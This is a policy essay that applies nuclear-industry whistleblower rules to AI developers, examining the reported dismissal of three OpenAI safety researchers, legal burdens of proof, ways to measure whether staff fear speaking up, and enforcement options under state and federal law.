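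Adverse actions include dismissal, demotion, a poor appraisal, refusal of a promotion, transfer to a less desirable job and denial of access. Denial of access matters at a nuclear plant because a worker who cannot enter the site cannot work. An AI company could do much the same to a safety researcher by cutting off access to an unreleased model, without changing the researcher's pay.

The third question is whether the company knew about the employee's complaint. The person who knew does not have to be the employee's direct supervisor. Suppose a vice president who has read a researcher's complaint tells a team leader to cut one job and suggests the researcher's. The company knows about the complaint through the vice president, even if the team leader does not.

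The fourth question is usually the hardest. Under the NRC's definition, an action is retaliatory if the company took it "at least in part" because of protected activity, even if the company also had a legitimate reason.

Managers rarely write down a retaliatory reason, so the NRC suggests looking for indirect signs. The dismissal may depart from the company's normal practice or its handling of earlier cases, the supervisor may seem to be in an unnecessary hurry, or the decision may conflict with the employee's past appraisals without a documented justification. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A company may have to act fast if it thinks someone is leaking secrets, and an employee with excellent appraisals can still break a serious rule.

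### Reviewing a decision before carrying it out

The NRC suggests that senior managers ask the four questions before the company acts, when a mistake is still easy to correct. It also wants companies to define their procedures for discipline and layoffs in advance and tell the workforce about them. A reviewer can then compare the proposed action with those procedures.

If the action passes the first assessment, the NRC recommends a second one of how it will look to everyone else. When colleagues could mistake a legitimate dismissal for retaliation, the 1996 policy statement recommends explaining the decision to them. Managers can also tell the employee why it is not retaliatory.

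Companies can also use a holding period. In the 1996 policy statement, this meant continuing the employee's pay and benefits during a dispute. In the 2005 guidance, the holding period starts earlier, before the company acts, and the company delays the proposed action until it has finished evaluating it. Both versions are voluntary.

At an AI company, the holding period would be of limited value unless the researcher's equity continued to vest, because salary may be the smaller part of their pay. A company worried about its secrets could put the researcher on paid leave without access to its systems. The researcher would still remember what they knew, but that would also be true after a dismissal.

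The NRC also suggests that companies treat an employee's self-reporting and prompt correction of an error as mitigating circumstances. It accepts that companies must hold people accountable, but warns that punishing someone who reported their own error can discourage others from reporting.

### What each side has to prove

If the company goes ahead with the dismissal and the employee brings a claim, section 211, SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act divide the burden of proof in almost the same way. The employee must show that protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the company's decision, though not necessarily the main one. The company then wins only if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires a party to show only that its version is more likely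 than not to be true.

Suppose an engineer reports a skipped safety test and, the same month, copies confidential files to a home computer. The company dismisses the engineer and cites the copying. If the report contributed to the dismissal at all, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer for the copying alone. Its best evidence would be that it had dismissed other people for copying similar files. If it had only warned them, it would probably lose.

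The employee does not have to prove that the company acted out of malice. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not show retaliatory intent, and the AI bill adopts that act's burdens of proof.

The remedies differ more.

| | Section 211 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the employee goes | Labor Department, then a federal court if there is no final decision after a year | California court | Labor Department, then a federal court if there is no final decision after 180 days |
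| Earliest reinstatement | After a judge has found for the employee | By temporary court order, on reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law | After the department's first investigation |
| Money | Back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs | Legal fees, with no list of damages | Double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs |

When a California court decides whether to grant a temporary order under SB 53, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A judge can therefore impose something close to a holding period, which the NRC considered making compulsory in 1997 but left to the companies. The order cannot stop a developer from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. SB 53's weakness is that an employee seeking lost pay would probably have to rely partly on the state's general whistleblower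 law, which uses the same burdens of proof.

The double back pay proposed in the federal bill would be a stronger deterrent than anything in section 211, but it would still be a small sum for a frontier developer. It might also cover little of the researcher's loss if most of that loss was unvested equity.

### What happened at OpenAI

The background to the October dismissals is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings on 26 August. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar shows that OpenAI pointed Congress to this work and to a second assessment by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

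On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang about three weeks later, two days after its president signed the White House accord, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). This opinion article is a partisan source because its three authors help AI whistleblowers, though it quotes both sides.

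OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers had violated company protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The company replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but it gave no details, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

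The press reported more specific allegations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

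The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR's investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job.
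- Balesni was working with executives, the board and other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He also says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error by OpenAI, and reported this within minutes.

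On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent 11 groups of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

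The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline or whether the researchers have since taken legal action. Unlike a committee's subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress does not compel a reply. The researchers also have no need to hurry, since a nuclear worker dismissed on 1 October would have until 30 March 2027 to complain to the Labor Department, and California generally allows longer for whistleblower lawsuits.

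### Applying the test to the dismissals

OpenAI announced the same reason for three dismissals, but a reviewer using the NRC's test would have to judge each one separately, because the company could have had good grounds for dismissing one researcher and poor grounds for dismissing another.

On the second question, nobody seriously disputes that dismissal is an adverse action, even when a company calls it parting ways. The reported phone checks are harder to classify, but they might count as adverse action if OpenAI made them a condition of keeping the job.

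Most of the disagreement about the facts bears on the other three questions.

| Fact in dispute or not yet public | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What each researcher had reported, and to whom, before the dismissal | Protected activity | A claim needs an earlier report that the law protects |
| Whether METR was one of OpenAI's own channels for this information | Protected activity | Telling METR might then count as telling the employer |
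| What the people who decided on the dismissals knew about earlier safety concerns | Knowledge | A company cannot punish a report it has never heard of |
| What the researchers sent over Signal | Reason | A leak of model designs would support OpenAI's account |
| What OpenAI told Korbak and Balesni when it dismissed them | Reason | Their accounts tie the decision to outside contacts |
| How OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules | Reason | Milder treatment would suggest a different motive |

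The researchers' letter to the oversight groups cannot be the protected activity because it was about their dismissals, and they made it public a week after OpenAI dismissed them. They would need to point to something earlier. Balesni's work with the board probably included warnings about monitoring, and Korbak may have criticised the company's handling of the Hugging Face incident. The published accounts of Wang's case describe an alleged breach and how she reported it, but no earlier safety concern, so it is least clear in her case whether there was any protected activity.

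The Democrats' letter mentions another possible protected activity. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If either of them was among the three, that warning would be much closer to a classic safety report than a conversation with METR is. It would also establish that the company knew about the protected activity, since executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

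Because the Signal chats used disappearing messages, OpenAI may be unable to show what left the company, and the researchers may be unable to show that nothing sensitive did. Turning the feature on is weak evidence of a leak, because many people use it routinely. It may still have broken a company rule about keeping records. If so, OpenAI could justify some discipline without proving a leak, but it would need to explain why it chose dismissal.

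In court, this uncertainty would help the researchers if they first showed that protected activity contributed to the decision, because OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence for its own account. Otherwise, the missing messages would matter much less.

The NRC's warning signs do not clearly show whether the dismissals were retaliation. The timing is suspicious because they came five weeks after METR's report, but an investigation into possible leaks would also have taken some weeks. OpenAI has described its reasons as mishandled information and as a lack of trust. These are compatible, though a reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI lost trust because of a breach or because of the outside contacts themselves. OpenAI's concern about security was plausible, as Free Press Journal also reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested and accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

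If Wang reported within minutes that she had opened the email, a reviewer following the NRC's advice would count that in her favour. OpenAI might answer that it dismissed her for something else. In either case, the reviewer would ask what had happened to other employees who opened messages they should not have seen.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute over its dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026. She had opposed a plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her alleged misconduct is unrelated to her safety concern, so a court could examine each separately. But OpenAI may have dismissed Korbak and Balesni for the same conversations they want protected. If the law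 protects those conversations, OpenAI can hardly use them as an independent reason for dismissal, although it could still object to any secrets the researchers revealed unnecessarily. If the law does not protect them, the researchers could lose on this point even if they are right about OpenAI's motive.

### Whether talking to an outside evaluator is protected

An AI rule like section 50.7 would probably not protect most of these conversations, because private evaluators are not among the recipients section 50.7 names. But its list of protected activities is not exhaustive, and the NRC notes that the Labor Department and the courts have interpreted protected activity broadly.

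Korbak would have the best argument because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so giving METR information about the incident was arguably a way of reporting it to OpenAI. Employees at Millstone were in a roughly similar position when they spoke to Little Harbor, except that the NRC had ordered the company to appoint an overseer and had approved its choice of Little Harbor. OpenAI could reply that METR was an outsider with a limited brief, and that Korbak was allowed to tell it only what the company had agreed to share.

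The argument is weaker for contacts that OpenAI had not arranged. OpenAI may have cited Redwood Research's assessment to Congress, but that did not authorise every private conversation with Redwood's staff.

What the researchers said matters as much as whom they told. Explaining to METR how a test environment was built is ordinary work, but telling METR that OpenAI had ignored warnings about that environment would look much more like a safety report.

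It should not count against Korbak that talking to METR was his job. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), a federal appeals court protected a nuclear plant quality inspector whose job was to find faults. California's general whistleblower law also protects reports that employees make as part of their duties. An AI law without this principle would be nearly useless to safety staff, who mostly learn about dangers through their work.

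The researchers would have a weaker claim under SB 53. The act does not list METR as a recipient, so a report to METR would fall outside it even if all three researchers were covered employees. The general law has one advantage here, because it also forbids employers to punish someone they believe may report a violation to the government. The researchers could use it if OpenAI had feared that their contacts with safety groups would lead to a complaint to the authorities.

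The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not apply because Congress has not passed it. If it had been in force, it would have protected reports to people who work for the employer and have authority to investigate misconduct. A court might have decided that METR was working for OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Redwood Research and the groups with which Balesni discussed monitoring would be much harder to describe that way.

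Legislators could remove most of this doubt by protecting reports to any evaluator a developer appoints to examine an incident or a model, as long as the information falls within the evaluator's task. The drawback is that, while outside evaluation remains voluntary, developers might respond by appointing fewer evaluators or giving them narrower tasks. But an evaluator is not much of a check on a company that can fire employees for answering the evaluator's questions candidly. A written list of what employees may share would also protect the company's secrets.

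### Why a lawful dismissal can still frighten colleagues

Even if OpenAI's account is correct and each of the three broke a clear rule, their colleagues do not know which rule or how they broke it, but they know that Korbak and Balesni both say the company objected to their contacts with outside safety groups. A researcher whom METR calls with a question therefore has good reason to say as little as possible, or to ask a lawyer first. This chilling effect exists whether or not OpenAI broke the law.

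The three researchers made a version of this argument in their letter. They feared that OpenAI's "internal and external communications" about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open discussion and disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

The NRC would expect a nuclear licensee in OpenAI's position to do more than deny retaliation. Before acting, senior managers would have checked each case against the four questions and considered how the dismissals would look, particularly so soon after an outside investigation. The licensee might have used a holding period, keeping the three on full pay but without access while someone unconnected with the dispute reviewed the evidence. It would have given each a specific reason.

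Afterwards, it would have explained to the remaining staff, as far as privacy allowed, why the dismissals were not retaliation. At an AI company, a useful explanation would cover what employees may still tell METR and other evaluators, which channels to use, and whom to ask when unsure. OpenAI could do this without disclosing anything about the three researchers. Saying only that they had mishandled sensitive information may make things worse, because colleagues would have to guess whether ordinary contact with an evaluator is now misconduct.

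Companies have an understandable reason to say little to staff about a dismissal, since anything they say can end up in a lawsuit, and a former employee may sue for defamation if it is wrong. A nuclear licensee faces the same risk, but its regulator can also ask it to state under oath what it has done about the dismissal's effect on the rest of its staff. OpenAI's lawyers did not have to weigh such a demand against the usual advice to keep quiet.

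## Finding out whether employees are afraid to speak

OpenAI's remaining researchers may or may not have become more guarded after the October dismissals. Frightened employees complain less, so neither the board nor a regulator can find out by waiting for complaints. The NRC's 2005 guidance describes several ways to check whether employees are afraid to speak, and most would work at an AI company. But the NRC warns that "no single indicator is sufficient in itself" to identify weaknesses, and that no absolute measurement shows that a workplace is unhealthy.

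### Asking employees

The NRC suggests surveys and interviews by an organisation independent of the people it questions. The questions can cover whether employees know the reporting channels and are willing to raise concerns, whether managers encourage them to, whether the channels work, and whether management can detect and prevent retaliation. The company can explain beforehand how it will protect identities and use the answers, and afterwards tell the workforce the results and what it plans to do about them.

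Some employees stay silent because they are afraid, others because they do not know where to go, and others because they expect nothing to happen, so it helps to ask about each reason separately. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the belief that nobody will act the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, and a survey that asked only about fear would miss it.

A company-wide average can also hide fear among the staff whose concerns matter most. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, 40 of whom test models for dangerous capabilities. Thirty of the testers and a tenth of the other staff are afraid to raise concerns. The company could truthfully report that 89 percent of its staff are unafraid.

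That would easily meet the standard in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. According to its notes on best practice, a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Davis-Besse reached 70 percent on a similar question, so the standard is low. A regulator should ask for results by team, and combine teams small enough for a manager to guess who answered what.

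The response rate matters as well. If 1,200 of the 3,000 employees reply and 90 percent of them are unafraid, the share of all employees who are unafraid could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent, depending on how many of the other 1,800 are afraid. Those employees may be busy or may distrust the survey.

Interviews allow follow-up questions, but the interviewer knows who is talking, so some people will give the safe answer. An outside interviewer would probably hear more than someone from the company. Exit interviews also help because a departing employee no longer has to worry about the next appraisal. The NRC suggests using exit interviews to collect concerns that people were not comfortable raising while employed, and offering to tell them later how the company resolved those concerns. However, departing employees are not typical of the workforce, and at an AI company they may still need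 the employer's goodwill to sell their shares.

The NRC also mentions observing people at work and asking staff to appraise their managers. An observer at a release meeting could see whether anyone challenges a test result, although people may behave better when watched.

### Counting reports

A company's own records are cheaper than a survey and available all year. One measure is the share of concerns that employees raise anonymously. A rising share may mean that employees have become less willing to give their names, but the share also rises when a company makes it easier to report anonymously. A low share may mean that employees doubt the anonymous channel hides their identity.

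Another measure is the number of concerns employees report to outside authorities for each one they raise internally. A rising ratio suggests that employees have lost faith in the company's channels. A low one is harder to interpret, because employees may be satisfied with the company or afraid to report anywhere. The NRC suggests making the same comparison for complaints of retaliation.

The number of unresolved concerns and how long they have been open show how well a company handles reports, rather than whether employees are afraid to make them. Still, people who wait months for an answer may not report again. A backlog can also grow for a good reason, such as more people coming forward. AI companies could add a more specific measure by counting the serious concerns about a model that were still open on the day of its release.

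The NRC also suggests looking at whether serious problems came to light because employees identified them, because outsiders found them, or because they caused trouble. After an event like the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator could ask who had noticed the weakness beforehand, whether they told anyone, and if not, why. This evidence arrives late, but it is about what people did in the face of a real danger rather than what they say they would do.

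### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer with 3,000 staff records the following figures over two years. All of them are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Internal concerns | 120 | 70 |
| Anonymous internal concerns | 24 | 35 |
| Anonymous share | 20% | 50% |
| Outside reports | 6 | 14 |
| Ratio of outside to internal reports | 5% | 20% |

Every line of the table is consistent with a workplace where people are becoming afraid. The most worrying change, which the table does not list, is that the number of concerns with a name attached fell by almost two thirds, from 96 to 35.

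Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in internal concerns or the rise in the anonymous share. It could more easily explain the change in outside reports, because there were only 20. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, 20 independent reports would still split 6 and 14, or more unevenly, about one time in nine.

A new hotline could explain the anonymous share, since some people who used to sign their reports would find it easier to call. It would also raise the ratio if an outside firm ran it and the company counted its calls as outside reports. It would not explain why the total fell by 50.

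Layoffs could explain the lower total in year two. The developer received 40 internal concerns per 1,000 employees in year one, and the rate in year two would be the same if it had cut its staff to 1,750. But layoffs make the remaining employees more anxious about their jobs, so fear of speaking up could also have contributed to the drop.

A public scandal could account for the outside reports. If ten of the 14 concerned the same widely reported incident, employees took only five separate matters outside, and counting matters instead of reports would lower the ratio to about 7 percent. Fewer internal concerns could even mean that the company had fixed its worst problems, although that would not make employees more likely to report anonymously.

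A new hotline, layoffs and a scandal in the same year could produce these figures without any increase in fear. A board should treat the figures as a reason to investigate. It could break them down by month and department to see whether the change began with the hotline or with another event, for example the dismissal of a well-known researcher. The authority that received the outside reports could ask the people who made them whether they had raised their concerns with the company first. A survey could then test any remaining explanation. A regulator could use the same figures to justify asking the company questions, as the NRC does in its chilling effect letters, but not to conclude that the company had done anything wrong.

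### What AI company employees have said

Nobody has published a survey that would let a regulator find out whether a frontier developer's employees are afraid to speak. The best-known evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers and campaigns for companies to publish their policies. Its *AI Companies* reports on interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. A large share of them did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or a trap.

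One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using the official channels. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, the most worried employees could be avoiding the training even at a company that reports high attendance.

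AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so "a large share" cannot be applied to the whole workforce. The interviews are good evidence that these fears exist at frontier developers, but they don't reliably show how common the fears are. AIWI's forum post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* also mentions an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, again based on conversations.

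AIWI is running a more systematic survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover concerns that employees could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI was still inviting responses in June 2026 and plans to publish a report.

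The survey has to protect respondents' identities while verifying that they work where they claim to. AIWI recruits through channels it can check, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It promises "no metadata collection" yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that a nervous employee might well notice. The respondents will also be volunteers, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so the results may show a regulator the industry's problems but not which companies have them.

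*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another study's finding that AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear damage to their reputations. "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers, so the finding is only weak evidence about those staff. But it points to a fear that a ban on retaliation would do little to reduce, since colleagues can think less of someone without the company taking any action.

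Other employees do talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who were alarmed by the gap between AI's power and human control over it. Leaks may show that internal channels have failed or that people want a public debate, and their absence may only mean that everyone is afraid of being caught. The Future of Life Institute therefore oversimplifies when it treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, on the theory that the company is resolving issues internally.

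### Ratings of whistleblowing policies

Outsiders know more about the companies' written policies than about their employees' opinions. The Future of Life Institute scored these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawing on international standards and the EU whistleblower directive. It used published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, available by 3 June 2026. The table shows its scores for five of the nine companies. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored 0.5 or less overall.

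| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

In the governance row, all nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, for example by tracking outcomes, delays, anonymous reports and retaliation. They also scored zero for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation. The institute gives zero when it has no information, so some companies may do these things privately.

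More strangely, its method gives Google, which has no public whistleblowing policy, a slightly higher score than OpenAI, which has one. Google's score relies on questionnaire answers that outsiders cannot check against the policy itself. OpenAI's answers show why such checks matter. It chose the option saying that its policy broadly protects disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, but added a note that mentioned only law enforcement agencies.

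A good policy also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator's emergency ruling exposed her to a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Employees deciding whether to speak will probably pay more attention to a case like that than to the policy.

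AIWI rates companies only on transparency. On its scale, a company can disclose that a policy exists, publish the policy, or publish evidence of how well the system works. None of the six companies it rated had reached the last level. AIWI listed OpenAI as the only one with a public policy, but Anthropic has since published its procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework.

### Who could collect the missing figures

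No regulator collects the numbers in the invented example from AI developers. California's attorney general will soon publish totals for some outside reports, but developers don't have to tell the state how many concerns employees raise internally, what share are anonymous or how long open concerns have been waiting. Even a conscientious board would struggle to calculate the ratio of outside to internal reports, because employees may report to California, a federal agency or the EU, and none of these has to tell the company. Nuclear companies can look up the NRC's published count of allegations for each large site.

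The board is still the easiest place to start, because the company could add these measures to the quarterly briefing that SB 53 already requires. Directors can see the underlying files and order changes. But they have a financial interest in good news, especially shortly before a share sale, so someone outside the company should check the figures.

An independent nonprofit has no such interest, but it lacks access to employees. AIWI told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees. Without a staff list, an outside group also cannot draw a random sample or calculate a response rate.

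A regulator could solve both problems by choosing one survey firm for every frontier developer and requiring the companies to supply staff lists. The firm would ask everyone, including contractors, the same questions and keep individual answers from both the employer and the government. Some questions should have right answers, such as which authorities an employee may contact, because people often think they understand a policy when they don't. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises these rules for lab staff, which would give the firm a starting point for writing the questions.

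Ganz and Koch want the authorities that receive complaints to publish anonymised figures on how many cases they handle, how long these take and how they end. Companies could publish similar figures about their own channels. Some already do: AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published whistleblowing statistics. But there are so few frontier developers that some figures would have to be rounded or combined over several years to avoid exposing individuals.

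### How a company could game the figures

The counts are easy to manipulate because the company decides what to record as a concern. In year two of the invented example, the developer could reclassify 130 routine bug reports from named employees as safety concerns. The internal total would rise to 200, the anonymous share would fall to 17.5 percent, and the ratio of outside to internal reports would fall to 7 percent. The figures would look almost as good as in year one, although the reclassification would not have made employees any less afraid to speak.

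The company could also improve its figures without anyone lying. It could shorten its backlog by closing concerns without fixing them, or reduce the share of concerns raised anonymously by making the hotline harder to use. It could survey employees just after paying bonuses, or have managers remind their teams how much a good result would mean to them.

A regulator can make such tricks harder by defining a safety concern in advance, setting the survey date itself, and having an auditor read a random sample of concern files, including closed ones. The auditor should ask the people who raised those concerns whether the company dealt with them.

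AIWI's list includes the share of people who leave the company after making a report, a figure that is especially hard to fake. An auditor could compare it with turnover among colleagues in similar jobs, and check what happens to the reporters' promotions, pay and access to models over the following year. The numbers at any one company would be small, and people leave for many reasons. But this comparison could pick up the "subtle, indirect consequences" that AIWI's interviewee expected, which would not appear in a count of dismissals.

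Managers will have more reason to manipulate all these figures if their bonuses depend on them. A target for fewer anonymous reports, for example, would reward a manager for frightening people out of reporting at all.

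## Enforcing the duty without a licence to withhold

A survey showing that employees are afraid to raise safety concerns changes little unless someone can make the company respond. Nuclear companies respond to the NRC because it can keep a reactor shut. No American agency has that legal power over an AI developer, so a sceptic could reasonably expect AI companies to respond to a speak-up duty by publishing a policy and then ignoring it.

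### The size of the missing threat

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at full power. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses about $960,000 of output for each idle day. Millstone's Unit 3 was idle for roughly 800 days before the Commission authorised its restart. At the same price, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $770 million of output over an outage that long, not counting repairs.

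The highest civil penalty in SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about the cost of one idle day. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face it, and even the smallest of them takes in $1 million of revenue in under 18 hours. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The penalty doesn't cover violations of the whistleblower provisions. The law's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies it to four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a banned false statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own safety framework. The rules on retaliation, gag clauses and internal channels are in a different code, and the penalty section does not mention them. A developer therefore risks $1 million for publishing its framework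 late, but not for firing the employee who reported the delay. California's general whistleblower law does carry a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation.

A company can close this gap itself, perhaps by accident. Its framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that will ensure the framework is carried out. If the company includes a promise that staff can raise concerns without retaliation, breaking that promise breaches the framework, and the $1 million penalty applies. But no company has to make the promise, and the risk of a penalty gives its lawyers a good reason to advise against it.

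But the objection overstates what the NRC did. Millstone and Davis-Besse were already shut for technical reasons, not because employees were afraid, when the NRC required progress on the workplace before they could restart.

AI developers also sometimes need to restart work they have paused. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume training. An AI regulator with the NRC's powers could have asked what had happened to employees' earlier warnings before it let training resume.

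The government also has some informal influence over releases. Hashim and colleagues write that a legal requirement to approve each model would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But this influence is a weak basis for questioning a company about its staff, because officials have no published criteria to apply and the company has no clear duty to answer.

### What could stand in for a licence

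Several existing laws and agreements could put pressure on a developer. Most can punish the company or compensate an employee, but few can make the company fix its work environment.

| Route | Who acts | Trigger | Maximum sanction | Can it repair a workplace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's claim | The employee | Retaliation or, in California, a banned gag clause | Reinstatement, money or an injunction, depending on the law | Rarely |
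| State AI laws | Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | The four failures above, or a missed audit in Illinois | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | No |
| Court order or settlement | A government lawyer and a judge | A violation of some other law | Depends on that law | Yes |
| Securities law | SEC | Misled investors, poor disclosure controls or a gag clause | Civil penalties and an order to stop | Partly |
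| Federal contract | The agency that buys the model | Breach of contract or serious misconduct | Termination and exclusion from new contracts | Yes, if the contract provides for it |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Breach of a commitment | A lawsuit | Partly |
| White House accord | Nobody with legal power | None | None | Only by persuasion |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Breach of the act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | Partly |

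### Employees and state attorneys general

Labor Department complaints and private lawsuits start with one employee and normally end with a remedy for that employee. The Labor Department will have no complaint process specifically for AI safety concerns unless Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) interprets SB 53 as limiting relief to injunctions and attorneys' fees.

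An injunction could still help more than one person. The section of SB 53 that bans retaliation also bans gag contracts and requires a notice of rights and an anonymous reporting channel. An employee could ask a judge to make the company drop a clause from everyone's contract or set up a missing reporting channel. That would fix part of the work environment, but a judge would find it much harder to order a company to regain its employees' trust. Someone would also have to sue their employer before a judge could order any of these changes.

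The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates no right to sue over breaches of its provisions, so Illinois employees depend on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The AI law adds a clause to that statute that protects any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. METR notes that the clause does not specify who may receive a disclosure, so it may cover disclosures to the press or the public, which California's law does not cover.

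New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section and rules out private lawsuits over violations. Employees there have to use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general statute that covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the large penalties. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when the governor signed the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill. Their support suggests that they find the penalties tolerable, so the penalties may not deter them.

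New York has the most promising tool for regulating how developers treat staff who raise concerns, even though its law never mentions whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, a broad power that California did not give its agency. New York will require each framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles internal governance. The department could try to require by rule that this description cover how staff raise concerns and how the company prevents retaliation. A company that then broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. But developers could fairly argue in court that the legislature left whistleblowing out on purpose.

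Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority. But the audit covers only the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not its separate section on whistleblowers, so an auditor could approve a company whose safety staff were too frightened to talk. Adding one cross-reference between the sections would fix this.

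California's attorney general might also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which a breach of almost any other law can count as an unfair business practice. Its penalties are small, at up to $2,500 per violation, but it also allows injunctions, so the state could act against a pattern of retaliation without waiting for each employee to sue.

### Courts, investors and government customers

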